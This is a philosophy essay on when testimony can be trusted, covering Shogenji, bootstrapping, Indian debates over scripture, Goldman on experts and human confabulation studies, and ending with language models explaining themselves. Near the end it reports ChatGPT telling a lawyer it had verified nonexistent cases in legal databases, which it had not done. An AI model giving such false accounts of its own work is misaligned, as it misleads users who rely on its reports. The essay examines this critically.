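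1. The interpreter adopts a joint hypothesis, that "amer" means bitter and that what people say is generally true.
2. If both parts are true, the speaker should tend to say "amer" when she tastes something that the interpreter finds bitter.
3. He watches her taste various samples. If she says "amer" at the bitter ones, the joint hypothesis becomes more probable, and if she doesn't, it becomes less probable.
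4. As such observations build up, he becomes more confident both that he has understood the word and that speakers are credible.

An interpreter could not make sense of people's statements if those statements were not generally true. Shogenji concludes that anyone who has learned to understand testimony has already gathered good evidence that it is credible. He applies this even to small children, whose parents deliberately name things the children are looking at. The experience that teaches a child the word "soup" also gives her evidence that her father calls things by their right names, even though she doesn't reason this out.

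Step 4 needs more support than Shogenji gives it, because evidence can make a joint hypothesis more probable without making each part more probable. In an extreme case, the hypothesis might be that "amer" means bitter and the moon is made of cheese. Hearing "amer" at the right moment would make the pair more probable, but only by making the claim about the word more probable. Shogenji replies that credibility is different from the claim about the moon, because without credibility the interpreter would have no good reason to expect the speaker to say "amer".

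This is true, but it doesn't guarantee that credibility becomes more probable each time, as some invented figures show. Suppose the interpreter gives the speaker a 0.5 chance of being credible and gives "amer" a separate 0.1 chance of meaning bitter. If she is credible and the word means bitter, she will say it at a bitter sample 90% of the time. If she is credible but the word means something else, she will say it only 2% of the time. If she isn't credible, she speaks at random and says it 30% of the time.

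| Bitter samples tasted, with "amer" said each time | Probability that "amer" means bitter and she is credible | Probability that she is credible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

After one sample, the joint hypothesis is over four times as probable as before, but the speaker is only about half as likely to be credible. Her credibility drops because the interpreter initially thought that, if she was credible, she probably meant something else by "amer" and so would hardly ever have said it in that situation, while a random chatterer was more likely to say it. By the fourth sample, random chatter explains her words poorly, and her credibility is well above where it started. So Shogenji is right about what happens as observations build up, at least when the alternative is a speaker who talks at random.

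Tasting the samples cannot, however, tell us whether "amer" means bitter and the speaker is truthful, or it means sweet and she always says the opposite of the truth. She would say "amer" at the same samples either way. A follower of Davidson would say that there is no real difference between the two hypotheses, since if everyone has always used "amer" for bitter things, it means bitter. This seems right, but then Shogenji may need some help from the theory of interpretation that Coady used against Hume.

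Graham describes a community whose members have poor memories. A child there could learn the language from what adults say about things in front of them, and still be wrong to believe most of what they say about anything else. If we can understand people whose testimony isn't generally true, we can't conclude that people's testimony is generally true because we understand them. Learning a language gives a child evidence that people describe visible things correctly, but she needs other evidence before she can trust what they say about places she hasn't seen, such as Australia.

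### Snow on the roof of a train

Shogenji also argues that reports of distant events often lead us to expect things we can observe. If someone reports heavy rain, we expect travellers to arrive late and baseball games to be called off, and we can find out whether this happens without having seen the rain.

In his main example, a hearer learns from a report that it is snowing in Maine, and she checks this by looking for snow on the roof of a southbound train. Although she uses her own eyes, the check may not be independent of testimony. The snow is relevant only if the train came from Maine, and she believes it did because people have told her that southbound trains usually do. Coady could say that her reasoning is circular.

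Shogenji answers by separating the fact that people made these reports from the assumption that the reports were true. The hearer knows firsthand that someone reported snow in Maine and that someone told her where the trains come from. She can keep both facts as background without believing either report. She can then treat the general credibility of testimony as part of what she is testing.

Let C be the claim that testimony is generally credible, R the fact that people made these two reports, and S the observation of snow on the roof. If testimony is credible, it is probably snowing in Maine and the train probably came from there, so snow on the roof is more likely than it would otherwise be:

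P(S | C & R) > P(S | R)

By the rules of probability, it follows that seeing the snow makes credibility more likely:

P(C | S & R) > P(C | R)

Multiplying both sides of the first inequality by P(C | R) gives P(S & C | R) > P(S | R) × P(C | R). Dividing both sides by P(S | R) then gives the second inequality. The derivation does not assume that C is true.

Suppose that after hearing the reports, but before looking, the hearer gives C a probability of 0.5. If testimony is credible, she gives snow on the roof a probability of 0.8 rather than 1, because the snow may have blown off. If testimony isn't credible, she gives it 0.2, because trains sometimes have snow on them anyway. The likelihood ratio for snow is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so seeing it moves the odds on C from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. A bare roof moves the odds to 1:4, a probability of 0.2. Before she looks, the two results are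 equally likely, so the average of 0.8 and 0.2 equals her starting probability of 0.5. She therefore can't expect in advance that looking will make her more confident in C, though it will if she finds snow.

The value of the check depends on both figures. If it is snowing heavily at the station too, the chance of snow on the roof might be 0.8 whatever is happening in Maine, and seeing it would leave C at 0.5. The hearer can estimate the figure of 0.2 from her own experience if she has often looked at trains, but if she relies on what a railway worker tells her, the figure depends on testimony.

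The numbers also overstate how much one glance at a train can show, because they are based on testimony being either all good or all bad. This reporter could be right about the snow even if most people are unreliable, and wrong even if most people are reliable, so the two chances should be closer together. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, seeing snow would raise the probability of C from 0.5 to only about 0.55.

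### False reports that fit together

A set of false reports might lead the hearer to expect the same observations as true ones would. While in Italy, Donald had a friend post letters from San Francisco so that a false story and its apparent confirmation would agree. Someone could likewise report snow in Maine and then have snow shovelled onto the train.

Suppose the hearer splits the 0.5 chance that testimony isn't credible into a 0.05 chance that speakers are telling a coordinated false story and a 0.45 chance that they are merely unreliable. The coordinated story would make snow on the roof just as likely as the truth would. With the original figures of 0.8 and 0.2, seeing snow raises the probability of C to about 0.75. More successful checks of the same kind will soon make mere unreliability very improbable. But credibility will remain ten times as probable as the coordinated story, so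 these checks can never raise the probability of C above 10/11, or about 0.91.

How much this matters depends on who is speaking. It would be extraordinary if everyone the hearer had ever met were coordinating a false story about the weather, so a 0.05 probability of coordination is far too high for testimony in general, and the ceiling should be much closer to 1. But 0.05 could be too low for a small group with a shared motive to deceive. To test what they say, the hearer needs a check they haven't prepared for, such as taking a different train without telling anyone.

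Pigden describes a case in which false reports pass every check the hearers can make. Several brains in vats are connected to a virtual world run by a scientist called Dr Input. They talk honestly to each other, and when one reports fruit on a nearby tree, another can go to the right place and seem to see it, but there is no tree and no fruit. Pigden uses the case against Coady, to show that people could learn a language from false testimony and later discover that the testimony was false, if Dr Input disconnected them and showed them the real world.

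The case is less of a problem for Shogenji, because the brains' own perception is just as wrong as what they tell each other. He assumes that perception is credible and asks whether it can support trust in testimony. A hearer who can't trust her eyes can't rely on seeing the tree, whether or not anyone tells her about it.

### Confirmation without trying

People may constantly test the reliability of testimony, though they rarely do so deliberately. Adler introduced this idea of *tacit confirmation* in a 1990 paper, and Shogenji uses it to answer the objection that checks are scarce. Beliefs we got from other people shape what we expect throughout the day. A woman on her way to a meeting catches the 8:15 train listed in the timetable, gets off at the stop a colleague recommended, and finds the office on the floor where the receptionist said it would be. Each time things turn out as she expected,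 the hypothesis that testimony is credible gains a little support.

Weak support can add up. Suppose each success is as weak as in the more realistic version of the train example, with a chance of 0.6 if testimony is credible and 0.5 if it isn't. Ten independent successes in a row would raise the probability that testimony is credible from 0.5 to about 0.86. Failures must count too, so if only five of the ten expectations came true, the probability would fall from 0.5 to about 0.45.

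Tacit confirmation therefore depends on noticing when things go wrong. Somebody who blames the traffic, her watch or bad luck each time a report misleads her will count only successes, whatever people tell her. Adler suggests that most of us err in the other direction, because we expect testimony to be correct, hardly notice when it is, and remember the exceptions. People who want to reach their meetings also have a good reason to notice when a report is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adler argues that if most of what we heard in ordinary conversation were false, most actions based on it would fail, and we would become less willing to believe people. He adds that this assumes we could choose to be more cautious, when we might have no better way to get the information.

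Many expectations also depend on several reports at once. If the woman finds the office, the colleague and the receptionist were probably both right. If she doesn't, she may not know which of them was wrong. Repeated experience can help her work this out, but a single failure often isn't enough.

### A gauge that certifies itself

In 2000 the American philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a procedure that resembles tacit confirmation but gives no support at all. A driver called Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge, although she has never checked it and knows nothing about its reliability. One day she reasons as follows:

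1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right this time.

She does this every day for a month, gets the same favorable result each time, and concludes that the gauge is very reliable. She never looks in the tank or compares the gauge with anything else.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Vogel used it to argue against the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge works well, that theory implies that Roxanne knows each day what the gauge reads and how full the tank is, and can easily come to know that the two agree. Yet she plainly hasn't learned that the gauge is reliable. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem faces any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

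Roxanne would have recorded a success every day whether the gauge worked or was stuck on "full". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so if she began by giving the gauge a 0.5 chance of being reliable, she should still give it 0.5 at the end of the month. The train is different because the roof could have been bare. A check is evidence that a source is reliable only if it could have come out against the source, and it is stronger evidence the more likely an unreliable source was to fail it.

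William Alston called this fault *epistemic circularity*. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Roxanne's premises don't include "The gauge is reliable", but she can accept step 2 only by relying on the gauge. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source really was reliable, but he saw that it couldn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones. A fortune-teller who used her crystal ball to check its past readings could also give it a perfect record.

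Alston was mainly interested in perception, which we can't check without using perception. Adler cites him in asking whether a ban on using past testimony to support testimony would also stop us from relying on the track record of our senses. But using a source to check itself isn't always as useless as what Roxanne does. If she reads the gauge before and after a long drive, a gauge stuck on "full" will fail the test, even though both readings come from that gauge. Similarly, if someone steps in what looks like a puddle and her foot stays dry, she has learned something about her eyes. Shogenji argued in an earlier paper that perception can confirm its own reliability without circularity, for essentially the same reason that testimony can.

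Cohen's problem applies directly to non-reductionism about testimony. Suppose ten strangers tell a fan the results of ten matches, and he has no reason to doubt any of them. According to Presumptive Right, he is justified in believing all ten results. He might then compare the strangers' reports with his new beliefs, find that they always agree, and conclude that strangers are remarkably accurate about sport. A non-reductionist should say that he was entitled to believe the results but not to use them to check the strangers' accuracy. This is reasonable, but she still has to explain why a belief that is good enough for telling his friends who won isn't good enough for this check. The likelihood ratio explains at least part of the difference, since the reports would have matched his beliefs whatever the strangers had said.

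Asking each stranger whether he is reliable would not help the fan, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

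## From claims that can be checked to claims that cannot

A hearer learns nothing by asking a source whether it is reliable, so she has to judge it by its other statements, some of which she can usually check. If the ones she checks turn out to be true, she may decide to trust the source on matters she cannot check. Philosophers in classical India argued about this inference for centuries because it offered a way to show that a sacred text was right about heaven or about how a person's actions affect a future life.

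### The trustworthy speaker in Nyāya

Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that studies the sources of knowledge, counts testimony as a source in its own right, alongside perception and inference. Its founding text, the *Nyāyasūtra* (about the second century), defines testimony as the assertion of a trustworthy person, as Picascia explains in *Our epistemic dependence on others* (2023). Vātsyāyana, its first known commentator, said that such a person knows the matter directly and wants to tell others about it faithfully. Fricker looks for much the same two qualities, competence and sincerity.

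Nyāya philosophers used the word "testimony" only for statements that give the hearer knowledge. By this definition, a lie only resembles testimony, much as seeing a mirage resembles seeing water.

They also held that the hearer doesn't have to know that the speaker is trustworthy. In a sixth-century commentary, Uddyotakara imagined an opponent who objects that testimony then isn't a separate source of knowledge, because the hearer either infers that the statement is true from knowing that the speaker is trustworthy, or sees for herself that it is true, which is perception. Uddyotakara answered that she needs to do neither. In the late ninth century, Jayanta added that checking a speaker's credibility confirms knowledge that the hearer gained when the speaker told her. This sounds like non-reductionism, except that the speaker must in fact be trustworthy, as on Lackey's account.

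Jayanta's argument for this view was partly practical. A sick man who won't take his doctor's medicine until he has his own evidence that it works will stay sick longer. A student who doubts every statement in a textbook will never finish it. If nothing suggests that the doctor or the textbook is wrong, it makes sense to go ahead, because the patient will soon find out whether the medicine works and the student whether the textbook is right.

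Jayanta was stricter about religion. The Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture, prescribes rites that require a great deal of money and effort, and rival philosophers disputed its authority. He thought it unreasonable to perform the rites without first confirming that the Veda was right, but nobody can observe whether a rite takes someone to heaven.

Earlier Nyāya writers had proposed an indirect way to confirm what the Veda says about heaven. According to *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, a short text on Nyāya and the Veda's authorship, they pointed to spells against snake poison and to Āyurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine, because people could see whether these worked. The same seers were supposed to have handed down the spells, the medical texts and the Veda, so success with patients counted as evidence for the Veda's claims about heaven.

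This argument has weaknesses even before we apply it to claims about heaven. A hearer's only evidence that the same seers were responsible for all these texts is tradition, which is itself testimony. Many people also survive snake bites without treatment, so a recovery after a spell is weak evidence that the spell worked unless people recover less often without one.

### Dharmakīrti's test for scripture

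The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga (about 480–540) recognised only perception and inference as sources of knowledge, and treated testimony as a kind of inference. Someone who learns about heaven from a trustworthy person has to infer from that person's reliability that the claim is true. According to Helmut Krasser, whose reading Picascia follows, Dignāga meant that trustworthy people are equally reliable about things we can verify and things we can't.

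Dharmakīrti, who wrote in the sixth or seventh century and was Dignāga's most famous commentator, didn't think we could know this. Honesty is a state of mind, and we can judge it only from what people say and do, which they can fake. A good record isn't proof either, because people who are reliable on one subject make mistakes on others. He thought a speaker's words by themselves are evidence only of what the speaker means to say.

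But Dharmakīrti still thought people needed scripture for some questions. We can see a table and infer a fire on a hill from its smoke, but ordinary people can neither see nor infer exactly which past action leads to which result in a later life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), he held that people should rely on scripture only for questions like this last one, and that perception and reasoning override even Buddhist scripture everywhere else.

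To choose between rival scriptures, he adapted a test that he credited to Dignāga. Eltschinger (2020), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt?*, sets out its two requirements:

- Whatever the scripture says about things we can perceive or infer must agree with perception and inference.
- The scripture must not contradict itself. For example, if it says that wrongdoing consists of desire and the acts that desire produces, it shouldn't also prescribe bathing and fire offerings to remove wrongdoing, since these leave the desire in place.

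Dharmakīrti presented the test as universal, but Eltschinger finds that in practice he used it only against non-Buddhist scriptures. He said, for instance, that the Veda fails the test because it teaches that a permanent soul exists. A neutral hearer can hardly check this the way she can check whether a medicine works. To agree that the Veda fails, she would have to accept Dharmakīrti's argument that nothing permanent can exist, which a Nyāya philosopher would not accept.

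Dharmakīrti didn't think passing the test proved a scripture right about hidden matters. He had ridiculed an opponent who argued that the whole Veda must be true because it correctly says that fire is a remedy for cold. This was like concluding that a fruit one hasn't tasted is sweet because it has the same colour as a sweet one, or that all the rice in a pot is cooked because some of it is. When the opponent replied that the Buddhists' own test relied on the same kind of inference, Dharmakīrti conceded that it did and that the inference was "not without problems". His test was better only because it examined every statement that people could examine, instead of a single trivial one. He refused to treat even the Buddha's statements about the structure of the universe as certain just because the Buddha had been right about other things.

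This concession partly reflects how much Dharmakīrti expected of an inference. Gillon and Hayes (2008), in *Dharmakīrti on the role of causation in inference*, explain that he didn't think repeated observation was enough. Even if two things have always appeared together, we may one day find one without the other, unless something in their nature connects them. Nothing connects words with facts in this way. A modern reader who is content with probabilities can accept this and still think a scripture that passes the test is more likely to be right.

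Dharmakīrti recommended acting on such a scripture despite the doubt. Farmers sow their fields although a drought may ruin the crop, and his commentator Śākyabuddhi said that it would be irrational to act only when certain. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because farmers have seen many harvests and will see this one, while someone who performs a rite for a future life has never seen the result of such a rite.

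Picascia thinks Nyāya better explains why people usually succeed when they act on what others tell them, since both schools held that successful action depends on knowledge. But an action can succeed if the belief behind it is merely true. If you tell me the well is behind the house and it is, I'll find water whether or not I *knew* it was there. Success in daily life therefore supports everyday testimony only in the way that Adler's tacit confirmation does, which both schools could accept. It gives very little support to statements about heaven, because everyday actions don't fail if those statements are false.

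### The inference, premise by premise

The Nyāya argument about medicine and Dharmakīrti's test both rely on an inference like this:

1. The claims from this source that the hearer has checked were nearly all true.
2. The claims she has checked are representative of the ones she can't check.
3. So the claims she can't check are probably nearly all true as well.
4. This is one of the claims she can't check.
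5. So it is probably true.

The hearer can establish premise 1 by honestly counting the source's successes and failures. Premise 2 is harder to establish. The checked claims are representative only if whatever made the source right about them also applies when it makes the unchecked claims. The two groups can differ in other ways.

Suppose the hearer checks twenty of a source's claims and finds them all true. If she picked them at random from everything the source said, this would be good evidence that the source is reliable, because a source that is wrong a fifth of the time would have only about a 1% chance of passing. But a source that is right about everything she can check and wrong about everything else would also pass, and she couldn't distinguish it from a source that is never wrong even with a thousand more checks of the same kind.

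She can, however, support premise 2 by learning why the source has been right. Dharmakīrti grouped the rice and fruit examples together, but the inference about the rice is much better. The same boiling water surrounds all the grains, so if a few from different parts of the pot are soft, the others probably are too. A fruit's colour is a much weaker guide to its taste, and a ripe-looking fruit can easily be sour. If the hearer knows how a source finds things out, she can ask whether the same method would work on the matters she can't check.

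Checking many different kinds of claim also helps a little. A source that has been right about medicine, farming and law is less likely to be completely unreliable on the next subject than one that has been right only about medicine. This is a good reason to follow Dharmakīrti and check as much as possible, though the subjects that can't be checked may still differ from all those that can.

### How a layman can judge an expert

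People make the same inference about experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two experts to believe when they disagree and he isn't able to judge the question himself. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- other experts' assessments of the two, including their qualifications;
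- signs of interest or bias;
- their past track records.

A novice who does not understand the arguments well enough to judge them can still notice whether each expert answers objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since a well-coached witness can answer that way without knowing the subject.

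Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't tell whether an expert's claims are true seems unable to know how often the expert has been right. Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to judge a claim at one time and easily able to at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2001 could only have guessed whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell by looking up.

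A layman doesn't have to understand a mechanic's repair to see that a car nobody else could start now runs. Success is also better evidence of skill when there were many ways to be wrong. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed it, especially if she does this repeatedly and her patients recover faster than people who go untreated.

The inference from claims that can be checked to claims that cannot is strongest in cases like eclipse prediction. Suppose a novice has seen an astronomer predict ten eclipses correctly and wonders whether to believe her prediction of one in 2130, which he won't live to see. She uses much the same calculation for all of them, so her record is good evidence for this prediction too. Her record is much weaker evidence for her opinion on whether there is life on other planets.

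Goldman then extends the novice's trust to people whom proven experts train or recommend. Like the chain of trust that Lipton considered, this trust gets weaker with each step, and each step needs its own version of premise 2. An astronomer who predicts eclipses very well may still teach poorly or recommend her friends too generously.

### Followers who add nothing

Goldman argues that counting the experts on each side can badly mislead a novice who can't find a track record. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word, for the same reason that copied reports add nothing to the original. Even a follower who accepts only 80% of the guru's opinions adds nothing unless she is more likely to accept the true ones than the false ones. She could manage this by looking into the question separately, or by listening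 to his reasons and trying seriously to find fault with them.

David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady) replied in 2006 that opinions can add evidence even when they aren't independent, and gave a qualified defence of giving weight to how many people hold a view. Jennifer Lackey has also argued that someone who depends on an expert may have judged for herself whether that expert is reliable. Both have a point, because most followers choose whom to follow. If a woman has listened to several gurus and left the ones who kept making mistakes, her decision to stay with this one is evidence in his favour.

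Her agreement then does add something by Goldman's own condition, since she is more likely to be following a guru who gets things right. What it supports depends on why followers choose their guru. If they stay because he is charming, their loyalty supports neither his weather forecasts nor his views on the afterlife. If they stay because his forecasts are good, their loyalty supports his next forecast, but it supports his views on the afterlife only if good forecasts are themselves evidence for those views.

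### Why a good record can mislead

Premise 2 can fail because the hidden claims need a different skill, because the source has a motive to mislead people only about those claims, or because the source knows which claims the hearer will check.

A difference in skill is easy to miss when the subjects seem closely related. A healer may know from long experience which plant brings down a fever and still be wrong about why it works. His patients can confirm that the fever went down, but this doesn't show that he understands the body, let alone the soul. Later Nyāya and Buddhist writers tried to solve this problem by tying a speaker's reliability to omniscience, since an omniscient speaker would know as much about heaven as about fevers. But people could test for omniscience only by using claims they can check, and a speaker who knew all the things people can check, but only those, would pass the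 same tests.

Even a source with the right skill may have a reason to mislead people only about claims they can't check. Suppose the healer also sells rites that are supposed to help people after they die. His patients complain and stop paying him if his medicine fails, but no living customer can find out whether the rites worked. He therefore has much less reason to be careful about the rites than about the medicine, so his record with fevers is weak evidence that he is honest about the rites.

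Evidence about a source's interests can help here. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who can't repeat the research would be unwise to treat the two groups of reports alike. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts he might consult have it too.

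A source that knows which claims the hearer will check can build a good record deliberately. Suppose an office requires receipts only for expense claims over £50. A dishonest employee can report every large expense accurately and invent small ones. After a year, her record on the checked claims is perfect, but it is no evidence about her small claims. Reporting small expenses accurately takes no special skill, and she would gain more by inventing large ones. She is honest about the large ones only because she expects the office to check them.

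The office can solve this problem by checking a tenth of all claims, chosen at random after she has submitted them. If she has invented twenty claims, and a check always exposes a false one, she has only about a 12% chance of getting away with it. The checked claims are now a fair sample, so a clean result is real evidence about the unchecked ones.

But this works only because the office *could* have checked any of the claims. A hearer has no way to check claims about life after death, or perhaps a speaker's claims about his own thoughts, so she can't include them in a random sample. For those she has to rely on what she knows about how the source could have found out, and what it would gain by misleading her.

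## Explanations that people and language models give of themselves

A woman who says she turned down a job because of the commute seems to be the only witness to her reason. If she said her train was late, other passengers could confirm it, but nobody else could observe her making up her mind about the job. Asking her again adds almost nothing, since she will probably repeat herself, and her friends mostly know only what she told them.

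People usually take her word for it anyway, because they assume she has *privileged access* to her own mind. Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states better than an outside observer could from the same public evidence. Someone with a headache doesn't have to infer it from her frown, as her doctor might. If she knew the reasons for her decisions just as directly, her word about them would be more reliable than anyone else's guess.

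A *self-explanation*, an account by a person or language model of why they gave a particular decision or answer, has consequences that other people can observe. If a woman says she turned down a job because of the commute, and that was the reason, she would probably have accepted the same job closer to home. Nobody can rerun her decision, but psychologists can give one group a choice with a certain feature and another group the same choice without it. If the feature changes what people choose, they can check whether anyone mentions it as a reason.

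### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed studies of how people explain their own behaviour and argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, they ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

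The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices by changing the smell of the clothes. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers like to look around before choosing, which favours whatever they see last. If so, seeing a pair of stockings last was part of the true explanation for choosing it, though few people would consider that a reason to call the stockings well made.

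In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as their reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

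Some of these reasons may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs didn't need the hint. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but not which of them were wrong. The stocking study has the same limitation.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, and that they learn what counts as plausible from the people around them. A much older experiment by Maier supports this. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third of them later said that his hint had helped. Some people had first seen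 him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

If people explain themselves by judging what is plausible, outsiders should be able to explain them just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a portfolio about a woman and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. They varied up to five factors, such as whether she was physically attractive, and measured how much each one changed the judgements. The participants said how much they thought each factor had influenced them. Observers who never saw the portfolio guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

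| Judgement | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers were equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Neither group did well on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is close to the definition of privileged access above.

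It is a good test, but failing it doesn't prove that someone has no access to her reasons. If a stranger hits you, you and a bystander can explain equally well why you dislike him. Correlations across five factors are also weak support for a general theory, and averages can hide people who understood their own case. Critics later argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the portfolio study found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

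The studies also can't show how often people's everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson, as they acknowledged, chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They added that most of the influences they had expected had no effect, so they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. They also accepted that people are often right about their reasons when the cause is obvious, as when a stranger hits them.

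### The wrong photograph

An experimenter who wants to show that a particular person's explanation is false has to know something about the choice that the person doesn't. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 pairs he secretly handed over the other photograph.

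Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even if we count people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. In a report on the website of The Psychologist, Johansson says that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

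Some people explained their choice by a feature found only in the face they had rejected. In the researchers' illustration, someone who has picked a blonde woman says that he chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been his reason. Psychologists call a sincere but false account a *confabulation*. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. So at least some of what they said came from the choice they had made.

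Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and of choices people hadn't made. This is a problem for a hearer who watches the speaker for signs of error or deceit, as Fricker recommends. Someone who explains a choice they didn't make isn't lying, and is as confident as they would be if they were right.

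If true and false explanations sound equally confident, then confidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and we should ignore it when judging whether an explanation is true. This doesn't tell us how many explanations are true. So the result that Johansson and colleagues report doesn't require the radical reading they mention, in which confabulation is normal and we would need an argument to show that any explanation was truthful.

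### Causes and present experience

These experiments show people making mistakes about why they chose something, but people may still know very well what they feel or think at the moment. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that everyone has direct access to a great deal of private knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who use the stocking experiment against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

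The shopper probably knows that the right-hand pair looks best to her. But if she says its position made no difference, she is making a claim about what she would have chosen if the pairs had been in another order. She can't learn that by attending to her own impressions, however carefully she does it. She would have to choose again with the stockings in a different order, preferably without knowing that anyone had moved them.

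The objection works less well for the photographs. The man who praises the woman's dark hair may well like it now that he is looking at it, so he could be right about his present feelings. But he wrongly believes he is holding the photograph he pointed to a few seconds ago. Even if people have privileged access to their present experience, that access evidently doesn't give them a reliable record of what they preferred a moment earlier.

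People still have authority on some subjects. A doctor should normally believe a patient who says that her knee hurts. If the patient adds that it hurts because of the damp weather, she is offering a theory about causes, and she has no special insight into whether it is true. Most self-explanations are partly theories of this kind.

### How language models come to explain themselves

Language models also explain their answers when asked. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how developers train one. They have the model go through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text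 and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, or *weights*, to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can answer a question by predicting a suitable reply piece by piece.

Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, to give it particular habits. Fine-tuning can, for example, make it politer or teach it to decline certain requests.

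Before the trained model produces each new piece of a reply, it computes a long series of numbers, layer by layer, called its *activations*. The activations depend on the text the model is processing, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Many models also write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give a final answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model's later predictions take it into account, but it doesn't list the activations that produced it.

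Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model turns down an application, and the applicant asks why. The causes of the decision were in the model's activations, but its reply may draw more on its training text, which contains many examples of people, including loan officers, explaining their decisions. Loan officers often write that an applicant's income was too low, so the model could produce the same sentence even if the applicant's postcode made the difference. Fine-tuning may make this worse, because people who rate explanations can reward the ones that sound sensible but usually can't tell which ones are true.

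In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent decisions that they had got from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. When one of the lawyers asked it whether the cases were real, it replied much as a careful researcher would, saying that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that it had not consulted any database and had no way of doing so.

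The model here is in much the same position as the observers in the portfolio study, who had never seen the portfolio but knew what people generally say about such judgements. Its explanations can still be right. The observers were very accurate about intelligence, and banks do often reject people because of their incomes.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the processes that generate their answers. They reason that a model produces its explanation by the same process of prediction as everything else, without any separate information about how that process works. This does not seem enough to establish their conclusion, because a model writing an explanation can draw on results from its processing of the earlier text, and these might contain information about how it reached the answer. Researchers have to find out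 by experiment whether the explanation uses any of that information.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and grounding

A self-explanation is *plausible* if it sounds convincing to its audience, so it may be plausible to one person and not to another. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis, where technical terms may impress a layman but a doctor can see that the reasoning is faulty. They also complain that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with a single human one, although people can explain the same decision in several reasonable ways.

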